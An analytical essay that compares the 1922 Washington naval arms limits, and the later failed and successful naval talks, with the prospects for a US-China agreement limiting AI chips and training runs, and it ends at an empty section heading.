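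AI chips differ from battleships even more sharply than from uranium. No civilian relied on a battleship, so the naval powers could break up the hulls and have nothing left to monitor. Scher and colleagues considered doing the same for AI by destroying the existing chips and closing the factories that make them. A country that wanted to cheat might then need a decade or more to rebuild. They decided against it because people would lose the benefits of the AI they already use. Since the chips would stay in service, their use would have to be checked continuously.

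Astral Codex Ten's *AI Chip Regulation Is Not A Dystopian Surveillance State* answers the privacy objection in defense of a related proposal, "Plan A" from AI Futures Project's *AI 2040*. In that scenario, American and Chinese action delays superintelligence until 2040. The essay points out that the plan's rules fall mainly on chip factories, data centers and the companies that buy the chips. H100 chips cost about $40,000 each, so phones don't contain them. Training a single frontier model on ordinary devices would take 5 to 10 percent of the world's phones and computers. The United States already has similar rules for addictive medicines such as Xanax, with registered factories and inspected pharmacies, and most people hardly notice them. The essay concedes that Plan A would eventually ban new open-weight models, and that this would be a real loss of freedom.

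This answer works well for people's own computers, but less well for the data-center chips they use over the internet. How much inspectors would learn about these users depends on what the inspectors have to find out. Readings of power and network traffic might be enough to tell training from inference, without anyone seeing users' messages.

That only works while existing models are safe to run. In 2025 Scher and colleagues thought that such models probably couldn't do much to advance AI research, which made monitoring easier. By June 2026 Scher expected AI systems to do a substantial share of AI research by the time any agreement took effect, "perhaps all of it." His 28 methods include monitoring the content of inference for forbidden research. An inspector, or an inspector's software, would then have to look at what people ask models to do, and the privacy objection would apply fully.

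### Which conditions exist and which governments would have to create

Some of the conditions behind the naval treaties also exist in AI. A few plants make the advanced chips, the United States and China are well ahead of other countries, and the largest data centers are hard to miss. Governments would have to create most of the other conditions. Officials would have to move chips to known places. Compute would remain a fair measure of a model's abilities only if governments stopped the research that keeps changing the relationship between the two. A state that left the agreement would need years to catch up because it had already given up its chips.

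The naval powers also had to create some of what they needed, such as the definition of standard displacement. But they were measuring ships that everyone could already see, and battleships stayed large and recognizable without further effort. Under the MIRI draft, inspectors and police would have to maintain the favorable conditions for as long as the agreement lasted.

Governments would also need tools that are not ready. Friedman notes in *AI 2040 Mistakes Technical Legibility for Political Feasibility* that Plan A seeks declarations covering about 99 percent of the world's AI compute, while its own assessment lists core work on inspections and large-scale monitoring as not started or not on track. Each side would still have to trust the other's initial count, the monitoring equipment and the inspectors. In 1922 the powers needed the political will to give up ships they could already count,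 whereas governments under these proposals would need it before they could make a reliable count.

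## The case that political interest, not technology, produced the treaties

*Five Arms Control Lessons for the 100th Anniversary* (Costlow 2022) argues that the powers limited battleships because their governments no longer wanted to pay for them, and that the nature of the ships mattered mainly for how the treaty worked. Matthew Costlow of the National Institute for Public Policy, a former Pentagon official, argues that treaties record decisions governments have already made at home, and that negotiators can't create a wish to disarm where none exists. Both the pessimists and the people who want to count chips start instead from the technology and ask what it allows. If Costlow is right, the first thing to ask about AI is whether Washington and Beijing want to stop, and only then whether inspectors can find the chips.

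### Decisions made at home

Costlow's first lesson rests on what the three largest naval powers were doing before the conference. In 1919 the British government told its armed services to assume in their planning that the empire would fight no great war for ten years, and deep cuts to the navy followed. The US Congress wanted to balance the budget and placate peace groups. In Japan the navy minister, Admiral Katō Tomosaburō, had planned the 1920 building program, known as the "eight-eight" fleet. When he heard of the American invitation, he said that "there was no chance of building an eight-eight fleet" and he wanted to scrap the plan when he could.

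Katō's remark is the best evidence for this view. He had more reason than anyone to defend the program, but he had given up on it before the bargaining began. The National Interest's *The Washington Conference 100 Years Later* describes a similar mood in London. Prime Minister David Lloyd George thought the age of the capital ship was over and ordered the navy's new civilian head to cut spending whatever the admirals said.

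The American evidence is more mixed, because Congress had turned against naval building while President Warren Harding still favored it. As president-elect in December 1920, Harding called for "a big navy and a big merchant marine," and in his first months in office he still wanted to finish the wartime building program. He invited the other powers only after Congress overwhelmingly passed Senator William Borah's resolution asking him to negotiate cuts with Britain and Japan. Even while preparing the American offer, Harding told a senior senator that he felt strongly about completing six battlecruisers.

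### The threat to outbuild

The second lesson is that a state's capacity to produce weapons matters, as well as its existing weapons. Britain had the largest fleet in 1921, but American shipyards and money could produce a larger one. Costlow argues that Britain and Japan negotiated because they feared losing a naval race and having to bargain later from a worse position. Harding intended to use that fear. A month before the conference, he told a friendly journalist off the record that he would first talk sweetly to the other powers, but that the United States would race them in earnest if they refused to agree.

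The Japanese navy's internal correspondence shows how the threat of a building race influenced Japan's decision. Japan had resolved to accept no less than 70 percent of American strength, and the Americans would not go above 60. During the talks Katō asked the navy's leaders in Tokyo what to do. They replied that they considered 70 percent "absolutely mandatory" and a successful conference "absolutely imperative." They warned that if the talks collapsed, a fiercer building race would follow, and "it is obvious that the Empire cannot compete with the United States numerically." They therefore accepted a lower figure. Katō told colleagues that the 60 percent ratio actually favored Japan because it limited two much richer countries. He was comparing it with the lower ratio Japan could expect after a race.

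British ministers reasoned similarly. Lloyd George warned them in December 1920 that in a building contest Britain would face "the greatest resources in the world." He also feared that the United States might retaliate by demanding harsh terms for repaying Britain's war debts.

Costlow's two lessons are hard to reconcile, because the American threat to keep building was empty if Congress had already decided to stop paying for battleships. The National Interest's account of Harding's plan partly resolves this. Harding expected that if Britain and Japan refused a generous offer, he could blame them and push the building program through Congress after all. He confided in Senator Henry Cabot Lodge, who did not "for a moment" believe that Britain and Japan would accept. The threat therefore depended on how Congress would react to a failed conference. Britain and Japan could only guess at that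 reaction, and neither wanted to test it.

### The Pacific settlement

Katō asked for a freeze on Pacific fortifications in return for accepting 60 percent. The United States, Britain and Japan agreed not to strengthen their fortifications or naval bases on many of their Pacific possessions, including Guam, the Philippines, Hong Kong and the Kurile Islands. The freeze did not cover Hawaii or Singapore. A fleet that crosses an ocean needs docks, fuel and repairs near the fighting, so the United States would have struggled to use its larger navy against Japan early in a war. The National Interest concludes that the bargain gave Japan naval dominance in the western Pacific despite its smaller fleet.

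In agreeing to the clause, Secretary of State Hughes traded away something he didn't expect to get, since he believed that Congress would never pay for major bases on Guam and in the Philippines in peacetime. This fits Costlow's first lesson well.

Two other treaties dealt with the politics of the region. In the Four-Power Treaty, the United States, Britain, Japan and France promised to respect one another's Pacific islands and to consult in a crisis. It replaced the alliance between Britain and Japan, which had made American planners worry about a war against both navies. The signatories of the Nine-Power Treaty agreed to respect China's territory and to keep China's trade open to all of them.

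These agreements calmed the dispute without ending it. Costlow notes that during the talks Japan changed its official description of the United States from a "hypothetical" enemy to an "inevitable" one. On the day Japan accepted 60 percent, another senior naval officer, Katō Kanji, was seen in tears, shouting that war with America had begun. The governments evidently needed little trust in each other to agree on battleships, though Costlow also links the resentment to later political violence in Japan.

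The Americans also had the advantage of reading Japan's diplomatic telegrams. Herbert Yardley, who ran the codebreaking office known as the Black Chamber, published some of them in a memoir in 1931. In a telegram of late November 1921, Tokyo told its delegates to avoid a clash with the United States, to fall back to 65 percent if they had to, and as a last resort to accept 60 percent with a limit on Pacific defenses. Hughes could therefore hold out with some confidence. But he had proposed the 60 percent figure more than two weeks before Tokyo sent the telegram, so codebreaking may explain why he did not compromise but cannot explain the figure itself. It also did not create Japan's willingness to settle, which the codebreakers only discovered.

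### What the conference changed

The race would not necessarily have ended without a conference. The National Interest calls the outcome "hardly inevitable," and a good deal of evidence supports this. Shortage of money had not stopped anyone by November 1921. Britain had funded four new battlecruisers that year, during a severe slump and two years after telling its services to expect no great war. Japan was spending almost a third of its national budget on its navy. American yards were still building the ships that Hughes offered to scrap, some of which were nearly finished.

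Each government wanted to stop, but only if the others stopped too. British ministers feared being "outdistanced" by the American program unless they spent overwhelming sums, and cutting their own program unilaterally would have put them further behind. Financial pressure might eventually have forced all three to slow down, at different times and with different fleets, but it would not alone have produced a ten-year building holiday beginning on the same day for everyone, a fixed ratio, or a freeze on bases.

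Costlow's later lessons also count against the strong form of his first. He argues that the treaty pushed Japan and Britain into building more powerful cruisers, and that it discouraged Congress from paying for new warships because legislators expected further limits. In his account, this slow American building helped tempt Japan to attack in 1941, before the US Navy could pull ahead. A treaty that only recorded existing decisions could not have had such effects. It seems fairer to say that domestic politics made the governments willing to stop building, while the conference determined whether they would stop together and on what terms. It is impossible to know how many of the unfinished ships would have entered service without the conference.

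### Who could outbuild whom in AI

In AI, the United States again looks like the country with the greater productive capacity. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said in November 2026 that China was "probably many years behind" in developing its own chips and the technology around them, according to Reuters' *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026). The most advanced chip that Chinese companies could buy with a license was the H200, which is not Nvidia's best. Bessent speaks for a government that restricts these sales, so he has a reason to say the restrictions are working. The best Chinese models are only some months behind the American ones, so the lag in chips has not yet produced an equally long lag in AI.

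Katō accepted an inferior ratio because he expected a race to end in a worse one. Chinese leaders would have the same reason to accept one if they shared Bessent's estimate, but they don't appear to. Bessent said that Chinese companies had ordered few H200s while the country built up its own supply. The Standard's *China US should work together to promote AI development governance Beijing* describes China as set on narrowing the American lead. A government that expects to catch up would lose by freezing the gap.

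Harding's threat also came with an offer that the United States would accept the same limits as Britain and Japan, so they could avoid an American building program by agreeing. In 2026 the American government has made no comparable offer on AI. Bessent said American laboratories had to keep their lead because it was the best defense against "dangerous" Chinese models. EconoTimes' *Trump Rejects Global AI Rules as Xi Urges U.S.-China Safety Coordination* (2026) reports that at the November summit President Trump opposed global rules that could constrain AI. China may have reason to fear a race, but agreeing to limits would not currently allow it to avoid one.

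The United States offered a naval limit in 1921 even though it expected to win the race, largely because taxpayers were paying for the ships and Congress could refuse to fund them. Private investors pay for most American AI, so this constraint is weaker. The leader in AI may also have more to gain. A bigger battle fleet promised superiority at sea only for as long as a country kept building, while some people expect the leader in AI to gain a decisive and lasting advantage. A government that believed this would give up far more by stopping than Harding did, a problem Daley raised about even modest agreements.

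A government that fears losing control of its own AI might want a limit even while winning. The naval powers never had this motive, since nobody in 1921 feared that a battleship would escape its own navy's control. Thorbecke (2026), in *The AI arms race has a new front*, argues that China's rulers have little reason to let autonomous machines operate without control if this threatens the Communist Party's hold on power. A Chinese government policy framework published in September 2026 added loss of control to its list of AI risks. But this fear favors a treaty only if leaders think that stopping alone would not protect them, and if it outweighs their fear of falling behind.

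### What the American and Chinese leaders agreed in 2026

Diplomacy between the United States and China on military AI began with little agreement. In November 2024 President Biden and President Xi Jinping affirmed that humans should control decisions to use nuclear weapons, Reuters reported in *Biden, Xi agreed that humans, not AI, should control nuclear weapons* (2024). The Standard notes that little further cooperation followed. Both countries later declined to join a declaration on responsible military AI at a summit in A Coruña, Spain, according to Geopolitechs' *U.S. and China Decline to Join Military AI Responsibility Declaration*.

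In May 2026 Trump and Xi met in Beijing and agreed to start a government dialogue on AI. DigiChina's *What Trump and Xi achieved in Beijing, and what they left unresolved* describes a wider easing of tensions around that meeting. The United States relaxed some export controls, including those on the H200 chip, and China suspended its controls on rare earths and other critical minerals until November. This somewhat resembles the bargain over Pacific bases, since each government had something the other wanted. But that bargain helped to secure a limit on ships, whereas relaxing chip controls gives China more chips for building AI.

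The September agreement was more specific. After Xi's state visit to the United States, the White House announced a "Super Intelligence Dialogue" on risks and benefits and a communication channel for serious incidents. "Super intelligence" is Trump's preferred term for AI. Berkowitz (2026) notes in *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions* that it was unclear which incidents would qualify or what each side would have to tell the other. China announced the same two steps in Xinhua's *China, U.S. agree to establish AI dialogue* (2026), so both governments at least acknowledged them publicly.

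The results of the November summit in Shenzhen are less clear. After returning from the talks, Bessent told CNBC that the leaders had agreed that humans must always be involved in military decisions made with AI, and that AI should not act autonomously in major military operations. According to Thorbecke, the Chinese account had one line on AI, calling for better coordination and for keeping the technology "always under human control." Trump said the two countries needed "joint guardrails" but gave no details. Udinmwen (2026), in *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI*, notes that neither side had explained how the military understanding would work. Ng (2026), in *Trump, Xi signal closeness in Shenzhen even as trade, tech disputes linger*, reports that disputes over chips and export controls also remained open.

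The two governments have agreed to talk, to warn each other, and to keep people in charge of major military operations, but none of these commitments limits what either country may build, including data centers. If Costlow is right, we would expect this from governments that want to avoid accidents but have not decided to slow down.

### Political upheaval as an opening

Costlow's argument could suggest that negotiators should wait until both governments want a limit. Jane Vaynman, whose work with Volpe and Coe supports much of the pessimists' case, is more hopeful about timing. Her 2026 book *Enemies in Agreement* counts about 225 arms control agreements since 1713 and argues that such agreements become more likely when domestic upheaval, such as a new leader or public unrest, makes a state's intentions harder to read. She leaves aside the debate over whether arms control only reflects what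 powerful states already want.

Uncertainty can make an agreement more likely in two ways. States that used to trust each other informally may *hedge* by signing a formal agreement with light reporting. Rivals that expected each other to cheat may take a *risk* on an agreement, but only with intensive monitoring. Suppose a government is 90 percent sure that its rival would cheat, and a change of leadership lowers this to 60 percent. It still thinks cheating is more likely than not, but the chance that the rival would comply has risen from 10 percent to 40, so a closely monitored agreement may now be worth trying.

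Vaynman opens with the 1987 treaty on intermediate-range missiles. American officials were arguing over whether the new Soviet leaders really meant to cooperate, while Soviet advisers were studying Reagan's falling popularity and his party's losses in the 1986 elections. The two sides signed within three months of a meeting in Reagan's Miami hotel about how much verification to demand.

The timing in 1921 also fits this account. Harding had replaced Wilson in March, and an assassin killed Japan's prime minister, Hara Takashi, eight days before the conference opened. The form of the treaty fits less well, because rivals taking a risk would be expected to demand close monitoring, but the naval powers relied on being able to see one another's battleships.

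An AI agreement between the United States and China, by contrast, would need intensive monitoring on Vaynman's account, because the two countries expect the worst of each other. Many of the tools for that monitoring are not ready. CNA's *Warm embrace, fragile truce* (2026) cites analysts who think that new American chip restrictions and shifting politics in Washington will strain relations with China. Vaynman's theory suggests that such shifts could also create an opening for an agreement, but governments could use it only if they had a workable way to check compliance.

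### How to tell whether both governments want a limit

Leaders' public statements are poor evidence of whether their governments will reach an agreement. In December 1920 Harding was calling for a big navy, and his talk of American naval dominance made Lloyd George angry enough to feel like ordering as many capital ships as Britain could build. Their governments signed the treaty fourteen months later. So neither Trump's opposition to global rules nor his talk of joint guardrails shows whether an AI agreement is within reach.

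An offer is more informative if acceptance would require the government making it to give something up. Hughes named the American ships he would scrap before naming any other country's. In AI, a government could similarly list its own large training runs or data centers that it would halt if the other government did the same. Other good signs would be paying for monitoring equipment and letting the other side test it, or an American offer to exchange chip controls for a limit on training. The most telling sign from China would be a willingness to accept a limit that left it behind.

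Katō's remarks, the navy's reply and Tokyo's telegram, the clearest evidence from 1921, were all private. Comparable documents on AI may exist, but outsiders are unlikely to see them for years. For now, they can watch what each country does at home. Thorbecke reports that Moonshot reduced the hacking abilities of its latest model, that Alibaba kept its more powerful version closed, and that Tencent published independent tests of its model's most serious risks. These changes are real, but companies made them, and they affect what the companies release more than what they build. Chinese officials have also announced plans for a law covering the whole life cycle of AI. A cap in that law on the size of training runs in China would be far stronger evidence than anything either leader said in Shenzhen, whether or not the United States promised a similar cap.

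## Weapons and talks on which the same naval powers failed to agree

At the Washington conference, the five governments that agreed on a battleship ratio also discussed aircraft, submarines and cruisers, but failed to limit the number of any of them. The delegates, budgets and voters were the same in every case, so none of these can explain why the governments agreed to limit battleships but not the other three.

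These failures to agree matter most for judging whether financial pressure explains the treaty. In his report as New Zealand's delegate, *Conference on the Limitation of Armaments*, Salmond (1922) called the treaty's purpose primarily financial. Governments could have saved money on submarines and cruisers too, so a shortage of money was not enough to produce an agreement.

### Aircraft in 1922

The conference asked a committee of experts to consider aircraft. At the end of December 1921 the experts said they could not recommend how many military airplanes each country should have, according to *Air Forces* (1921), a press cable from Washington in the Taranaki Daily News. They reasoned that nobody could limit the peacetime airplanes that a country could easily convert for war. They also left rules for the use of aircraft in war to a wider conference.

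The committee could count military airplanes, and Aviation Week (1922) printed its tables of each power's authorized and actual air strength. The difficulty was that these figures left out commercial airplanes, which a country could also fly in wartime and which were growing in number. The same issue reported that France's commercial fleet had expanded from 46 airplanes to 258 in three years.

Captain J. O. Fisher of the US Navy argued in an introduction to Royse's *Aerial Bombardment* (1928) that if every nation sank its warships and combat planes, the country with the largest merchant fleet could arm it and command the sea, and the country with the largest commercial air fleet could command the air. A limit on purely military aircraft would have favored the country with the most civilian aircraft.

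Royse explains such failures differently, arguing that conferences prohibit only weapons that states can do without. Governments agreed at The Hague not to drop projectiles from balloons when balloons were practically worthless for bombing. By 1921 airplanes were much more promising. American bombers sank an old German battleship in a test that year, and Salmond warned that the treaty did not restrict the growth of aircraft, which he considered the most formidable future threat to the battleship. The powers might have refused to limit aircraft even if there had been no passenger flights.

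The limits on aircraft carriers give some support to the committee's reason. The powers capped total carrier tonnage at 135,000 tons each for the United States and Britain, 81,000 for Japan, and 60,000 each for France and Italy. Carriers carried the same promising weapon, aircraft, but had no close civilian equivalent. They were also large, expensive and few, so dual use may not fully explain why the powers limited carriers but not aircraft.

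### Submarines in 1922

Britain wanted to abolish submarines because German ones had nearly cut off its supplies during the war. According to Salmond, only nine or ten had operated near the British coast at any one time, but Britain had needed about 3,000 vessels to deal with them. Lord Lee, the minister in charge of the Royal Navy, offered to scrap Britain's whole submarine fleet, which he described as the largest in the world, if the other powers scrapped theirs.

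France refused to abolish submarines. Its delegates called them a defensive weapon for countries that could not afford many battleships, and France had just accepted a low limit on its own battleships. Italy and Japan also opposed abolition, as the U.S. Naval Institute's *Submarines and Disarmament Conferences* points out, although popular accounts often blame France alone. The American advisory committee opposed it too. Douglas, in *The Submarine and the Washington Conference of 1921*, quotes an American naval captain who thought that other countries' submarines might deter Britain from going to war.

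These positions followed from each navy's strength. Over a century earlier, the British admiral Earl St. Vincent had criticized his prime minister for funding the inventor Robert Fulton's underwater bombs, calling them "a mode of war which they who commanded the seas did not want." The United States had taken the weaker navy's side in 1856, when it refused to give up privateers, private ships licensed to attack enemy trade, arguing that abolishing them would help countries with large navies.

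With abolition off the table, the delegates tried to agree on tonnage:

- Hughes's opening plan allowed 90,000 tons of submarines each for the United States and Britain and 54,000 for Japan.
- Britain suggested half as much for all three.
- Hughes then proposed 60,000 tons each for Britain and the United States, while the others would keep what they had: 31,391 tons for France, 31,452 for Japan and about 21,000 for Italy.
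- Britain accepted. Italy would accept if France did not get more than Italy. Japan insisted on 54,000 tons.
- France demanded 90,000 tons, nearly three times its existing fleet.

In Douglas's account, the delegates argued about how many submarines each country should have, not about whether anyone could hide them. The discrepancy they found in their figures arose only because the British had been using a submarine's surface weight and the Americans its greater submerged weight.

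The French demand also prevented a limit on the number of cruisers and destroyers, which Britain used to hunt submarines. Arthur Balfour, Britain's chief delegate, wrote to Hughes that "no limitation of anti-submarine vessels would seem consistent with our national safety." Winston Churchill had secretly told him to hold this position even if the conference collapsed. The treaty therefore capped the size of cruisers but not their number.

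The five powers did sign a separate treaty that prohibited submarine attacks on merchant ships. France never ratified it, so it never came into force.

### Cruisers at Geneva in 1927

A cruiser was a fast, lightly armored warship that scouted for the battle fleet and protected or attacked merchant shipping. With new battleships forbidden, navies turned to cruisers. Most existing ones displaced between 6,000 and 7,500 tons, but American planners wanted ships at the treaty's upper limit of 10,000 tons. *Peace and Disarmament* (Fanning, 1994) shows that American officers were already asking for ships of this size in 1920, before the treaty set the limit, because they had few bases in the Pacific and needed ships that could carry a great deal of fuel.

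President Calvin Coolidge invited the powers to Geneva to settle the matter. France and Italy did not take part officially, which left the United States, Britain and Japan. On 20 June 1927 the Americans proposed to extend the 5:5:3 ratio to cruisers, with a total tonnage of 250,000 to 300,000 each for the United States and Britain and 150,000 to 180,000 for Japan.

The British wanted to divide cruisers into two classes. They would accept the ratio for heavy cruisers with 8-inch guns, but not for cruisers of up to 7,500 tons with 6-inch guns, which they needed in large numbers to protect trade routes across the empire. Their figures came to 607,950 tons, about twice the highest American proposal. In early July the Americans said they would not consider more than 400,000 tons. Japan suggested 450,000 tons each for Britain and the United States and 300,000 for itself.

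The British described their needs as "absolute," meaning they did not depend on the size of the American fleet. According to Time's *International Cruiser Crux*, the American delegate Hugh Gibson tested this by suggesting that Britain could have most of its small cruisers if the United States had slightly more large ones. William Bridgeman, the chief British delegate, replied, "Of course we would build up to your 10,000 tonners, ship for ship." Gibson told reporters there was "no such thing as absolute needs."

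Bridgeman had earlier agreed in private that the United States could have as many cruisers as Britain, but the British cabinet reversed this for small cruisers. Churchill, then running the Treasury, thought a failed conference would do little harm. He expected the Americans to build perhaps ten cruisers, and to go slowly if Britain did. The United States had been able to give up battleships it was already building in 1921, but in 1927 it had not yet launched any of its new heavy cruisers, so Britain had less to fear from a race and less to gain from stopping one. The conference broke up on 4 August.

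Fanning suggests several reasons for the deadlock. Memories of the war were fading, and prosperity had eased the fear of economic collapse, so the governments were probably less short of money than in 1921. Admirals also had much more influence over the negotiations than they had in Washington, where Hughes had overruled his own naval advisers. A lobbyist for American shipbuilders was also working against an agreement.

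The three governments disagreed about ships not yet built. None doubted that it could count the others' cruisers, and *From 1 June to 1 July* (U.S. Naval Institute, 1927) reports that on the second day the delegates set up an expert committee to agree on each navy's existing tonnage.

### The London agreement of 1930

Relations between Britain and the United States hit a low point after Geneva, according to Hall (1982), in an Oxford thesis on naval limitation. Yet less than three years later, in London, they agreed with Japan on limits for cruisers. The treaty set these totals, in tons:

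| | United States | Britain | Japan |
|---|---|---|---|
| Heavy cruisers | 180,000 | 146,800 | 108,400 |
| Light cruisers | 143,500 | 192,200 | 100,450 |
| All cruisers | 323,500 | 339,000 | 208,850 |

Britain settled for far less than it had demanded in 1927. The United States got more of the long-range ships it wanted for the Pacific, and Britain got more of the small ones it wanted for its trade routes. The idea of two classes had helped to divide the delegates at Geneva, but now it made it possible to satisfy both navies. The three powers also limited themselves to 52,700 tons of submarines each. France and Italy did not agree to these totals, and the treaty let a signatory exceed its limits if another country's shipbuilding threatened it.

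Cruisers themselves had not changed much. *The Road to the 1930 London Naval Conference* says that governments had concluded from Geneva that technical specialists could not reach an agreement and should only advise. London and Washington also had new leaders, and the Depression had begun, so lack of money may have helped. But Fanning notes that countries lost interest in disarmament as the Depression deepened, so any such effect did not last long.

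### Comparing the cases

One way to find out which condition mattered is to compare two cases that differ in only one. If they turned out differently, that condition is the likely reason. The table lists the cases, with battleships and carriers for comparison.

| Case | Few parties? | Easy to see? | Civilian counterpart? | Short of money? | Compatible interests? | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
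| Battleships and battlecruisers, 1922 | Five | Yes | No | Yes | Yes, after bargaining | Ratio and building holiday |
| Aircraft carriers, 1922 | Five | Yes | No close one | Yes | Yes | Limits on total tonnage |
| Aircraft, 1922 | Five | Military ones, in peacetime | Yes | Yes | Unclear | No limit |
| Submarines, 1922 | Five | Fairly, in port or under construction | No | Yes | No | No limit |
| Cruisers, 1922 | Five | Yes | Partly | Yes | No | Limit on size only |
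| Cruisers, 1927 | Three | Yes | Partly | Less so | No | No agreement |
| Cruisers, 1930 | Three | Yes | Partly | Increasingly | Yes, after bargaining | Limits on total tonnage |

("Partly" refers to merchant ships, which navies could arm to do some of a cruiser's work.)

The closest comparison is between battleships and cruisers in 1922, when the same five governments agreed to limit their battleship fleets but not their cruiser fleets. Both were large ships that everyone could see, and the governments were trying to save money on both. The main difference was that Britain could accept equality with the United States in battleships but thought it needed more cruisers as long as France could build submarines. So tight budgets were not sufficient either, even with few parties and visible weapons.

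The cruiser talks of 1927 and 1930 support the same conclusion. The same three countries negotiated over equally visible ships both times, so neither factor can explain why the talks failed in 1927 and succeeded in 1930. Several other things changed between the two conferences, including the leaders, the role of the admirals and the state of the economy, and two conferences are too few to show how much each change contributed.

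It is harder to tell from the record whether any condition was necessary. All the weapons that the powers limited were easy to see, so no case shows whether they would have agreed to limit something they could not watch. Aircraft are the only case with a close civilian counterpart, but they were also new, cheap and improving quickly, and any of these traits alone might have prevented a limit.

The "compatible interests" column fits the outcomes best, but it is also the easiest to fill in afterwards, because one can assume that any governments that signed had compatible enough interests. The evidence is better for submarines, because American naval officers and British ministers had written down what they would refuse before the talks failed. Geneva is less clear, since Bridgeman had briefly conceded equality and the British cabinet was divided.

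The rows are also not all independent cases. Britain refused to limit cruisers in 1922 largely because France had refused to limit submarines, so these two failures had much the same cause.

### What the cases suggest for AI

France defended the submarine because it was a cheap way to offset a weakness in battleships. A country with fewer advanced chips may value open-weight models and algorithmic progress for the same reason, since they let it do more with the hardware it has. It would find limits on both hard to accept unless it got something in return. The submarine dispute also shows how a country outside an agreement can undermine it. If a third country were building AI systems for cyberattacks, the United States and China might each insist on keeping whatever AI they needed for defense. The London treaty suggests a partial remedy, in which the leading powers limit themselves but can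 exceed the limit if an outsider becomes a threat.

In the cruiser talks, Britain and the United States both wanted a limit but disagreed about what would be fair. They used cruisers for different purposes, and a single total suited neither. American and Chinese negotiators could have a similar argument over whether to count chips, the size of training runs or the computing power available for inference. Separate limits for different kinds of computing might help, as separate classes of cruiser did in 1930. That agreement followed the failure at Geneva, so one unsuccessful round of talks doesn't mean later ones will fail.

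Aircraft are the closest parallel to AI and the least encouraging one. Five governments badly wanted to save money and were already agreeing on battleships, but they did not limit aircraft, because civilian aircraft were too easy to convert to military use. General-purpose AI models are even easier to convert. Fisher's point also applies to AI. If governments limited only military AI, the country with the most civilian chips would gain an advantage, and its rival would have good reason to refuse such a limit.

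The aircraft precedent is unfavorable for AI even if Royse is right that governments left aircraft unlimited mainly because they expected too much from them, and that the problem of civilian aircraft was secondary. Governments also expect a great deal from AI.

The 1922 equivalent of MIRI's proposed cap on all large training runs would have been a limit on every airplane, including airliners. The naval powers did not adopt such a limit even though commercial aviation was tiny, and AI companies and their customers would lose far more from a cap now. To agree to one, governments would have to believe that AI is much more dangerous than they thought airplanes were.

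The powers could not agree to limit airplanes, but they did limit aircraft carriers. Governments might similarly limit only the largest AI data centers. This would restrain the biggest training runs, but developers could still run finished models elsewhere, much as airplanes could still fly from land.

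## How many parties have to agree

France was not part of the battleship race of 1921, but its demand for submarines led Britain to refuse a limit on cruisers. The number of governments an agreement needs therefore depends on which ones could upset the balance later, as well as which ones are racing now. For AI, that number could be as low as two or very large.

### Signatories, racers and outsiders

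Five states signed the Washington treaty, but only the United States, Britain and Japan were racing to build capital ships. The war had halted construction in France and Italy. The French delegates nevertheless asked for about 350,000 tons. Hughes appealed directly to their prime minister, Aristide Briand, who accepted 175,000 tons on condition that the same proportion would not apply to cruisers and submarines. Italy wanted as much tonnage as France, which the French disliked. They had two coasts and a larger empire to defend, so equal fleets would leave them weaker than Italy in the Mediterranean.

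Germany and Soviet Russia did not attend the Washington conference. The Treaty of Versailles had left Germany with six old battleships and did not let it replace them with anything above 10,000 tons. Hughes did not invite Soviet Russia, whose government the United States did not recognize and whose navy was in ruins. Brazil, Argentina and Chile had bought their few powerful battleships from British and American yards. The Washington treaty closed off this source by banning its signatories from building oversize ships for foreign customers, and the signatories also promised not to sell or give away their own warships. Five signatures were enough partly because those five countries controlled which battleships nearly every other country could get.

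Germany could build its own ships, and in 1929 it laid down the *Deutschland*, officially within its 10,000-ton limit. The ship's 11-inch guns would have made it a capital ship under the Washington treaty, but Germany had not signed that treaty. France responded in 1932 with the *Dunkerque*, of 26,500 tons, and Italy in 1934 with two battleships of a nominal 35,000 tons each. In June 1935 Britain tried to contain German building with a bilateral agreement that allowed Germany 35 percent of British tonnage. With Britain's ceiling at 525,000 tons, Germany could have 183,750 tons of capital ships, more than the Washington treaty allowed France. Britain signed without French consent, and four months later France laid down a 35,000-ton battleship, exceeding the 70,000 tons of new construction that the Washington treaty allowed it.

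The outsider and the two minor signatories made the treaty system harder to renew, but they did not cause its collapse, because Japan had already given notice of withdrawal by then.

### The arithmetic of ratios

If each of n parties compares itself with every other, there are n(n − 1)/2 comparisons. Three parties have 3, five have 10 and ten have 45. Negotiators don't need a separate figure for each pair, because a single scale sets every ratio. The scale for the five powers in 1922 was about 5:5:3:1.7:1.7. But each government can object to any ratio that concerns it, and a concession to one government changes its position relative to all the others. When Japan kept the *Mutsu*, both the United States and Britain wanted something in return.

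Alliances cause a harder problem. Two rivals can both feel safe with equal fleets. Three rivals might each want a fleet as large as the other two combined, which for fleets of size a, b and c means:

a ≥ b + c, b ≥ a + c, c ≥ a + b

Adding the three conditions gives a + b + c ≥ 2(a + b + c), which is impossible unless nobody has any ships. Even two of the three parties can't have this security at once, because adding the first two conditions gives 0 ≥ 2c. If n parties have equal fleets, each has 1/(n − 1) of the others' combined strength, which is half for three parties, a quarter for five and a ninth for ten.

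Under the tonnage ratio, each of the three main navies was well short of matching the other two:

| | Own ceiling (tons) | Other two combined | Own fleet as a share of the other two |
|---|---|---|---|
| United States | 525,000 | 840,000 | 62.5% |
| Britain | 525,000 | 840,000 | 62.5% |
| Japan | 315,000 | 1,050,000 | 30% |

The ratio was therefore tolerable only if no two of the three powers expected to fight the third together, which is why the Americans cared so much about ending the alliance between Britain and Japan. Britain gave up any return to the standard it had adopted in 1889, a fleet equal to the next two largest combined. Distance also helped, since none of the three could easily send its whole fleet across an ocean.

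Maurer and Maurer (2023), in *The Challenge of Tripolar Arms Competition*, explain how three governments got past these difficulties. They consider it extremely hard to balance the demands of several great powers in one negotiation, and they credit American strength for much of the success of 1922. Britain and Japan both expected to lose an arms race with the United States, which made the bargain simpler than the number of parties suggests.

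The same reasoning later worked against the treaty. According to Maurer and Maurer, Japanese naval leaders in the 1930s concluded that American shipyards would matter little if Americans lacked the will to use them. Franklin Roosevelt seemed to prove them right by holding back until the late 1930s.

Maurer and Maurer, writing about nuclear weapons, doubt that the United States, China and Russia can repeat the success of 1922. They expect China to refuse limits until its arsenal has caught up, and recommend that the United States arm more heavily to make negotiation attractive. But they note that the British and Japanese governments were also under domestic pressure to spend less, and they see no such pressure in China. Without it, American arming might only speed up the race. Maurer and Maurer also discuss the 1922 treaty as a matter for three powers, leaving aside France and Italy.

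### States with the hardware

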